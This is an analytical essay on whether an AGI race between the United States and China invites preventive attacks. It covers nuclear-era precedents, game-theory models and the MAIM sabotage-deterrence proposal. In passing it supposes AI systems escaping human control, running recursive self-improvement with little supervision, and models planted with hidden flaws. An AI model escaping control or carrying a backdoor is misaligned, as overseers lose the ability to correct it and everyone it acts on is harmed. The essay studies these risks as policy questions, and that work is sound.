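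| Leader with AGI strikes a nuclear-armed follower | 0.7 | 30 | 0.2 | 400 | −59 | −5 | Holds back |

The follower has more to fear from the future than the leader does, but it holds back because its attack would probably fail. The leader attacks a weak follower but not one that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China, which has nuclear weapons, is among the countries best placed to catch up with an American AI monopoly, so there is good reason to expect the absolute risk of war to be low.

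A state with a monopoly might also have no need to attack, because its lead could last anyway. It has the most reason to use force if its monopoly is very valuable but about to end, and even then it could try export controls or sabotage first.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was in nearly this position from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build a bomb, but the Truman administration never did so.

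One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly was that an attack might not have worked. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might then have overrun western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In mid-1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

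The United States faced a similar choice over China in the early 1960s. Kennedy's officials studied ways to stop the Chinese nuclear programme, and in July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

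These decisions are some evidence against the idea that states are especially tempted to defend a monopoly by force. The Soviet case is the better test, because by 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons and there was no monopoly left to defend. But American leaders did not believe that the first Soviet bombs would leave the United States at Moscow's mercy. A government that expected a rival's AGI to leave it at the rival's mercy would have a stronger motive to attack.

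### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programmes in countries that had no nuclear weapons.

| Target | What happened | Response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad | No military retaliation at the time | Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme |
| Syria, September 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar | None | Syria did not rebuild the reactor |
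| Iran, June 2025 | Israel attacked nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States bombed three sites | Missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar | The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026 |

The Syrian case is the clearest success. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. The attack on Iraq may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no well-organised weapons programme before 1981 and that the attack led it to start one.

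Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps systematically studied attacks on nuclear programmes in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). Their data cover attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. Governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that a sufficiently threatened state would accept substantial harm to stop a nuclear programme.

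All three conditions arguably apply to a possible US attack on China. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and the two governments disagree about much of world politics. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it does not show whether a state would risk the much worse consequences of attacking a nuclear power.

The closest case is the Soviet Union's dispute with China in 1969. After border clashes that year, Soviet officials asked how other governments would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not carry out the strike, even though China, which had tested nuclear weapons, had few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities.

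An AI industry would also be a different kind of target from a nuclear programme. Iraq's and Syria's programmes each depended heavily on a single reactor, and a country without one cannot easily make plutonium. The United States has many large data centres, and a developer can keep copies of its model weights in several places. An attacker could estimate how much uranium Iran had enriched, but would have much more trouble judging how close a laboratory was to AGI. Banks and hospitals also rely on data centres, so an attack would harm more people who had nothing to do with the race.

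Data centres are easier to hit, however. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, while most data centres are ordinary buildings above ground. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that an attacker cannot stop AGI by destroying a few of them. Dispersing them could conflict with efforts to prevent theft. Katzke and Futerman note that extreme security would probably require a state to concentrate its project in fewer places, which would make it more vulnerable to a single attack.

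### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this and will act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that these assumptions are true, but argue that if they are, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have a reason to attack it.

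A full-scale attack would make little sense, because American nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the rival as the project it feared. But the rival might think it could keep a limited attack from growing into a nuclear war. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons to destroy enough of the American project to remove its lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that it would have to attack before the project was finished. If the rival could still deter the United States after that point, superintelligence would not have given the United States a decisive advantage.

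If foreign spies can steal the project's results, the United States will struggle to keep its lead, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject each of them.

The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is. One reply is that the United States would then have no reason to race, since the usual argument for racing is that its rivals are racing.

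The United States might try to hide its progress in AI, but this is unlikely to work because a rival could monitor electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

The rival might also expect to win the race, but this would require the race to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

In one reported war game about an AI race, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence here because the players do not suffer the consequences of a war.

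### Does the trap follow?

The assumptions give a rival a motive to attack, but they don't show that it would. The rival would also have to believe that the attack would destroy enough to remove the American lead and that the war would stay limited. If superintelligence determines which states survive, the United States would have as strong a reason to defend its project as the rival has to destroy it. Each side would then doubt that the other would keep the war limited. This makes attacks more dangerous, which should deter some of them.

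Katzke and Futerman also dismiss too quickly the case where a rival doesn't yet recognise the importance of superintelligence. The United States might expect China to recognise it later and race to finish first. It would then be racing before China had a reason to attack.

Their argument is more convincing if it claims only that racing raises the risk of war. An example they give for a different purpose helps show how much this matters. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. On these numbers, the United States would choose to build.

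Now add a chance w that the project provokes a war that is equally bad. The total chance of disaster from building becomes

w + 0.1(1 − w).

This exceeds 20% if w is above about 11%, so racing can be a mistake even if an attack is unlikely. The result would change if building did more to reduce China's chance of getting superintelligence, or if a limited war were much less harmful than the other disasters.

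### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman compare the AI race to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is better if t is above one in nine, so with payoffs like these, a state needs only modest trust in its rival to prefer holding back.

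Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends mostly on the small prize for racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever the other did, which is close to what supporters of racing believe. Katzke and Futerman defend the low figure by arguing that a winner could lose control of its superintelligence, or that the few people who controlled it could gain power over their own country. An AI strong enough to defeat the world's armies would be especially dangerous if it escaped control. Their argument therefore relies more on what could happen to the winner than on the risk of an attack.

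### Is faster progress safer?

Kreps, who studied nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues in a collection with colleagues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments would know little about their rivals' capabilities and intentions and might miscalculate. A faster and more open race could be safer because it would give governments similar expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. AGI itself might then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

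Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, thinks the speed is the problem. He says companies and countries that fear losing cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already happening in the AI industry. In 2025 he forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do on computers. It would also make cyberattacks much easier to carry out and biological weapons much easier to develop. He warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

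Faster AI progress could shorten the uncertain period in which a state might attack, but it could also raise the chance of an attack in each year. It lowers the total chance only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the annual chance. If the annual chance is 3% for ten years, the total is about 26%. If faster progress cuts the period to two years but raises the annual chance to 15%, the total is about 28%.

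The RAND study supports Brundage on this point because it finds that leaders are more likely to attack when they expect rapid change. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which does not require a fast race. Governments could exchange information during a slow race, and they might hide more in a fast one for fear of helping their rivals. The collection's editors likewise think much depends on whether competition makes openness less likely.

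### RAND's prisoner's dilemma model

Some researchers have used game theory to ask whether two rational countries would race even if both knew it was dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when an AGI race has this structure.

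Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B.

If both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

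Suppose the other country is cautious. By accelerating, a country raises its own chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. It also causes the loss c. It therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the other country accelerates, both will lose c in any case, so a country does better by accelerating too, however large c is.

The table uses invented numbers, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 30%. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting c.

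| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If c is 30, each country prefers to be cautious as long as the other is. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is a race, because neither country wants to be the only cautious one.

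Danger alone is therefore not enough to prevent a race. With c at 30, a country does better by being cautious only if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance (16 divided by 30) that the other will be cautious too. This supports Abraham and colleagues' recommendation that the United States and China find ways to verify each other's commitments.

They also model a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody builds AGI, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI instead. Let C be a country's earnings per round if both are cautious, and F its earnings if it accelerates alone. If the countries fix their strategies in advance, mutual caution is stable when

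((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When c is 10, the bracketed term is 6. Caution then has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than acceleration if p is 90%, but 6 more if p is 50%. Countries should therefore find it easier to cooperate while AGI is still distant. But caution might not yield more from ordinary AI at all, since accelerating might also produce better products sooner.

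The model does not estimate c, so it can't show whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that both countries agree about the risks. If one believed that c was 10 and the other that it was 30, the first would accelerate, and the second would follow once it expected the first to do so.

### The suicide region

Tan's (2025) model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is bleaker, because in it, making the possible disaster worse never makes a country less willing to deploy AGI.

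Two countries are racing, and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI. V is the economic value of AGI, and I is the cost of deploying it. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises as the countries spend more time on safety research. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the other receives a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The leader's payoff is

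(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's payoff is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each country wants to be the leader if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out, so a country deploys when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Deploying has a positive expected value only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where a country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

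Suppose that AGI is worth 20, deploying it costs 10, it is 80% likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss if AGI is unsafe (D) | A country deploys if V is above | Deploying is worthwhile if V is above | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −14 | −20 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | −194 | −200 |

In both rows, the country deploys even though it expects a loss, because it would lose 6 more if its rival deployed instead. A worse disaster widens the suicide region but doesn't change the decision.

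Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a nuclear attack can expect peace to continue, which has a payoff of about zero in the model, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to attack. In the AGI race, a country that waits still suffers if its rival's AGI goes wrong.

The problem is worse if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer. Suppose a country believes its AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. If the loss from an unsafe AGI, D, is 100, deploying first appears to the country to prevent an expected loss of 20. This is more than the cost of deploying, so the country would deploy even if AGI had no economic value.

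### What the suicide region assumes

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other will deploy. Tan accepts that this differs from RAND's model, where the countries choose before the race begins. He studies a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given.

Suppose instead that the rival has a chance h of also holding back for good, an outcome worth zero to both countries. With D at 100, waiting is worth −20(1 − h) and deploying is worth −14, so waiting is better if h is above 30%. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls to 3%. A worse disaster makes a country much more willing to wait, which reverses Tan's main result. The size of the disaster doesn't matter only if the country is certain that its rival will deploy.

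The assumption that the follower gets nothing also matters. In the example with D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives 40% of the value of AGI, because there is less to gain from being first.

Tan thinks events fit his model, because the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of the dangers. But leaders who did not believe the warnings would have behaved the same way, as Rendall and colleagues would expect.

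### Adding attacks to the models

In both models, countries can choose how fast to develop or deploy AGI but cannot attack each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), includes attacks. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but in the simplest version of his model, each does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry less stable. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

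Such dangers could also encourage an attack. Suppose a country in Tan's example can strike its rival's AGI project, with a 50% chance of stopping it for good, and the rival deploys if the strike fails. With D at 100, striking is worth −10 minus the country's losses from the strike itself, compared with −14 for deploying, so striking is better only if those losses are below 4. With D at 1,000, striking is worth −100 minus those losses, compared with −194 for deploying, so the country would accept losses of up to 94.

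A government that feared a disaster and was certain its rival would deploy its AI might therefore prefer attacking to winning the race. The attacker's expected losses include the risk of nuclear retaliation, so they could easily exceed 94 if the rival had nuclear weapons.

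## Can threats of sabotage keep AI rivals in check?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the temptation to attack a rival's AI project as a deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power has less reason to try to dominate its rivals through AI if it expects them to wreck the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data.

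### The proposal

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If the project succeeds, the United States could develop new weapons faster than China could respond, and might even disarm it. If the project goes wrong, an AI that escapes American control could harm everyone, including China. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reduce the danger of losing control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that even America's allies would have reason to fear that danger.

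Threats of sabotage are mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country that started one might turn a few months' lead into an enormous one. It would also supervise its AI systems less while they became more capable.

A state that feared such a project would respond in steps, first spying on it and then sabotaging it covertly, for example by interfering with a training run. If that failed, the state could turn to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies. The last step on this escalation ladder would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop the project before the next one.

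Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to keep these threats from causing a war by mistake. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would let rivals inspect data centres, perhaps using AI inspectors, to check that the chips were running a consumer chatbot and not a recursion. They would also avoid hardening AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance.

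### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will threaten and sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone plans it, and describes this situation as already approaching. It recommends that governments accept the situation and make it more stable. Someone could agree with the prediction and still think that governments should try to prevent the sabotage.

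Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the saboteur, and gives his own estimate of each, assuming the previous steps have happened.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% |

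Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, and they leave out the case where deterrence works best. If the United States held back because it expected sabotage, China would not need to attack, so the second step would not happen.

China might not foresee the danger. IAPS observes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect the United States to have a decisive advantage but not use it, because even a confrontation the United States was sure to win could take resources away from a fast-growing economy or put some American cities at risk.

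### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed the attacker too, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's society | The rival's AI project |
| When a state carries it out | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its project |
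| What triggers it | Incoming missiles | A judgement about what the rival is building |
| What the victim can do afterwards | Very little | Rebuild and try again |

Tan, whose model of the AGI race includes the suicide region, explains why the threat would have to come early. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a state gains V from a successful first strike. The strike costs I and disarms the enemy with probability π. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking is worthwhile only if

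V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose the strike costs 10 and has a 90% chance of success. If retaliation would cost 100, the state strikes when V is above about 22. If retaliation would cost 1,000, V has to be above about 122.

Tan argues that the threat of retaliation cannot deter countries in an AGI race, because the loser would be too weak to carry it out. MAIM is meant to avoid this problem by having the threatened country act before it has lost. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether it provides a secure second strike, because it does not depend on retaliation.

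That answers part of the criticism but reveals another weakness. Under MAIM, a country has to keep deciding whether a rival's research has become dangerous enough to attack, whereas under MAD it can safely do nothing as long as it sees no missiles coming.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear trigger, visible attacks and a very high chance that retaliation would succeed. They conclude that MAIM lacks, or might lack, each of these. For MAIM to work, rivals have to be able to see dangerous progress, know where the red line is and believe the threat. Sabotage also has to delay the project enough to matter.

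### Can rivals see dangerous progress?

Satellites can find large data centres, and analysts can estimate how many chips they hold. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that hardware is an unreliable guide to progress. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much, and neither shows up in satellite images. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by what it had achieved with comparatively little hardware.

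A government could also see real activity and misread it. In Arnold's example, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. China could also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is.

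Even good spying would produce many false alarms if rivals rarely tried to start a recursion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has started one. Spies notice 90% of real attempts, but also raise the alarm in 10% of cases where there is no attempt. An alarm is then correct only about 32% of the time. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, that rises to about 83%.

A frightened government might act on the weaker evidence anyway. If it thinks missing a real attempt would be ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever the chance of a real attempt exceeds about 9%. In the example without inspections, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

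Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Without an agreement, governments would still spy on each other, misread what they saw and perhaps attack. This reasonably supports the idea that MAIM could improve on an unregulated race, but it does not show that rivals could see enough for deterrence to work.

Inspections would help, but a state first has to get its rival to accept them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a dangerous project that it can't find without inspections. It could instead threaten assets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated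 to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist this as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept inspections because an opaque race that each side treats as a national emergency would be worse for both. But states would still have to trust each other enough to allow the first inspection. Spying could take the place of inspections for a while, though a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too. AI Frontiers warns that this could increase tensions and speed up the race.

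### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human involvement would clearly justify sabotage. But AI research is being automated gradually, and there is no agreed way to tell a laboratory that relies heavily on AI from one that has begun recursive self-improvement. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents are already so important to AI engineering that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may have begun.

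MIRI objects that a red line at recursion comes too late, because once a laboratory has AI systems that can do all its research, it may need very little time to switch them from ordinary programming to developing superintelligence. MIRI does not object to using force against AI projects. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium, with countries willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

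An earlier line based on what AI systems can do would also be hard to apply. A model trained to write ordinary software will probably also get better at AI research. Even its developers cannot predict exactly how capable it will be, and a foreign government would know less than they do. The developers can also keep improving the model after training by giving it new tools.

A state could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Suppose each of ten steps towards superintelligence would harm a rival by 5 units, and launching an attack would harm the rival by 20. Attacking to stop one step is not worthwhile, but attacking to stop all ten is, because together they would do 50 units of harm. The tactic works only if the rival considers each step separately or cannot tell where the steps are leading.

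Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. How destructive it would have to be is unclear, but nobody seems eager to test the limit. IAPS gives a similar example. There is no published rule for exactly when a NATO country will shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. If a government misjudges what its rival will tolerate, the rival can use mild sabotage as a warning before doing anything worse.

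Ambiguity can probably deter, but a laboratory could cross even a well-understood line by accident. Its managers may not know whether their next model will be able to take over the research, whereas a pilot knows when a plane has crossed a border.

MIRI thinks a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Those projections could be wrong, since nobody has observed a recursion. If it took only days, the only defence would be to draw the line earlier.

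MIRI proposes doing that by limiting advanced chip production or the amount of compute that anyone may concentrate in data centres. Such limits would be much easier for other governments to monitor, but would also delay the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections designed for MAIM could later support earlier red lines, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much AI development to allow in the meantime.

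Governments could also set a red line by agreement. In September 2026, before a summit between Xi and Trump, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, urged the two leaders to contain models that improve themselves and to create joint early-warning systems. The proposal is close to the red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors want, but it relies on a treaty and does not mention sabotage.

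### Would sabotage delay a project enough?

A developer that discovers damage to a training run can go back to a saved copy from before the attack. Attacks on equipment may also miss most of it. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium enrichment machines in Iran but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware of different types, spread over many sites, would be even harder to disable all at once.

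In exercises where players acted out an AI race, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued developing AI more slowly. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, had not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

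If sabotage only slows projects down, its effect depends on which project it slows more. In this example, the leader needs 24 months to finish and the follower needs 30. A sabotaged project loses a third of its working time.

| Who suffers sabotage | Leader finishes after | Follower finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | 30 months |
| Both | 36 months | 45 months |
| Only the leader | 36 months | 30 months |

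When sabotage damages both countries equally, the leader still wins and its lead grows from six months to nine. The follower benefits only if it can do more damage than it suffers. But both countries gain an extra year before anyone has superintelligence, which they could use for safety research or negotiation.

Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers could do much more damage than this. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few enormous buildings, which give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Many laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting against all of this would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research.

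A saboteur could also make a developer distrust a model that still works. IAPS notes that China might insert a hidden flaw into an American model, or claim to have. The United States might then hesitate to use the model in its armed forces, which it would have to do to gain a decisive advantage.

The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia caused outages lasting from days to more than six months. The attacks show that the buildings are vulnerable, but not how long a well-funded frontier developer with many sites would take to recover.

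The threat of an attack might still not deter a state from starting an AI project. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would in a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

Suppose superintelligence is worth G to a state, a project costs K, and sabotage stops the project for good with probability s. Racing is better than giving up if

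(1 − s)G > K.

If G is 100 and K is 10, sabotage deters the state only if it works more than 90% of the time. If the rival also threatened punishment that would cost the state 50 whether or not the project survived, sabotage would need to work only 40% of the time. MIRI expects a MAIM regime to need this kind of punishment, which would make the regime much more likely to escalate. It also notes that a cautious government might give up even if sabotage were less likely to work, to avoid gambling a huge investment.

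Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the RAND objection. States can threaten to sabotage only projects that use the most dangerous methods, so a rival can stop racing and still develop AI. Suppose a slower, better-supervised project is worth 70, costs the same 10, and provokes no sabotage. Racing is now the worse choice if sabotage works more than 30% of the time. This answer depends on rivals being able to tell the two kinds of project apart, so the problems of visibility and red lines apply here too.

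### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state that attacked American data centres would risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if Washington thinks they would, it will not believe their threats of sabotage.

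Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if the possibility of nuclear retaliation protects the American power grid from cyberattack, it might protect American data centres as well. Their essay does not resolve this objection, which may be the most serious one to MAIM because it applies even if rivals can see each other's projects and know how to damage them. The United States could strengthen the protection by announcing that it would retaliate harshly for any sabotage.

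Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that norms will change, but a threat that depends on new norms will be hard to believe until then.

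Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They expect that a visible intelligence explosion would make governments more willing to take that risk. If so, the threat would be most believable when there was least time left to act on it.

Some kinds of sabotage would be less of a break with the past. As IAPS points out, governments already carry out cyberattacks on each other, and strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. But China has issued many "final warnings" in past disputes without following through, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

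Escalating in small steps could make such a threat more credible. In the September 2026 column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but each can do something that makes a fire more likely. A government that would lose 1,000 units in a war would not deliberately start one to avoid losing 100. But it might well take a step with a 2% risk of that war, which is an expected loss of 20. Five such steps carry a total risk of almost 10%.

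Kluth compares the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. He thinks this fits better than the stable deterrence of the Cold War, because AI is changing so quickly. The comparison also suits MAIM's escalation ladder, since each government would hope the other backed down first.

Keeping sabotage secret also conflicts with using it as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start. They also want early sabotage to show rivals where the red lines are. But an anonymous attack cannot do that, because the victim does not know whose line it has crossed or which government to negotiate with.

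Even a believable threat could fail if the state making it kept racing. The United States would have little reason to slow down if China sabotaged American AI while expanding its own. IAPS thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself.

An agreement between the United States and China would still leave out Russia, which has more reason to use sabotage because it cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

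### Should governments build the regime?

Governments that wanted MAIM to work would have to leave their own AI projects vulnerable. According to IAPS, this could include using remote data centres and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could look inside. This is nearly the opposite of the hardening and dispersal that RAND's study of preventive attack recommends. Vulnerability could prevent an attack by reassuring a rival that it can still stop the project later, and hardening could do so by making an attack less likely to succeed.

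Weak security would also make models easier to steal. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft can be a kind of sabotage under MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the countries. A narrower gap might reassure China, but it would not reduce the danger of losing control of the AI, since more governments would then have it.

The United States could also reject the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the country hardens and conceals its AI projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would preserve the chance of an American victory, which some people in Washington may not want to give up.

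Whether MAIM is worth its risks depends heavily on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. IAPS compares three outcomes: a war caused by sabotage, a joint slowdown, and an American race without sabotage. Suppose war is worth 0, a safe future shared with China is worth 80, and one dominated by the United States is worth 100. A joint slowdown that avoids war gives developers enough time for an 80% chance of making superintelligence safe, so it is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64. The table shows the highest risk of war worth accepting for the slowdown.

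| Chance of safe superintelligence if the United States races | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 70% | None, because racing is better |

Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause should therefore accept even a very dangerous version of MAIM, while someone who expects safety to be fairly easy should reject even the safest version. The result also depends on whose values are used. If Chinese leaders valued a safe future dominated by the United States at only 10, they would accept up to a 92% risk of war in the middle row, compared with 22% for an American.

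## Do companies use force, or only submit to it?

In a system of mutual sabotage, governments would threaten data centres that mostly belong to private companies. These companies also compete with each other, but almost entirely on price and product. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, try to win each other's customers but don't sabotage each other's facilities.

### Why companies rarely fight

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. The state's police and courts protect a company's property, make its customers pay and punish people who steal from it. In January 2026, for example, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

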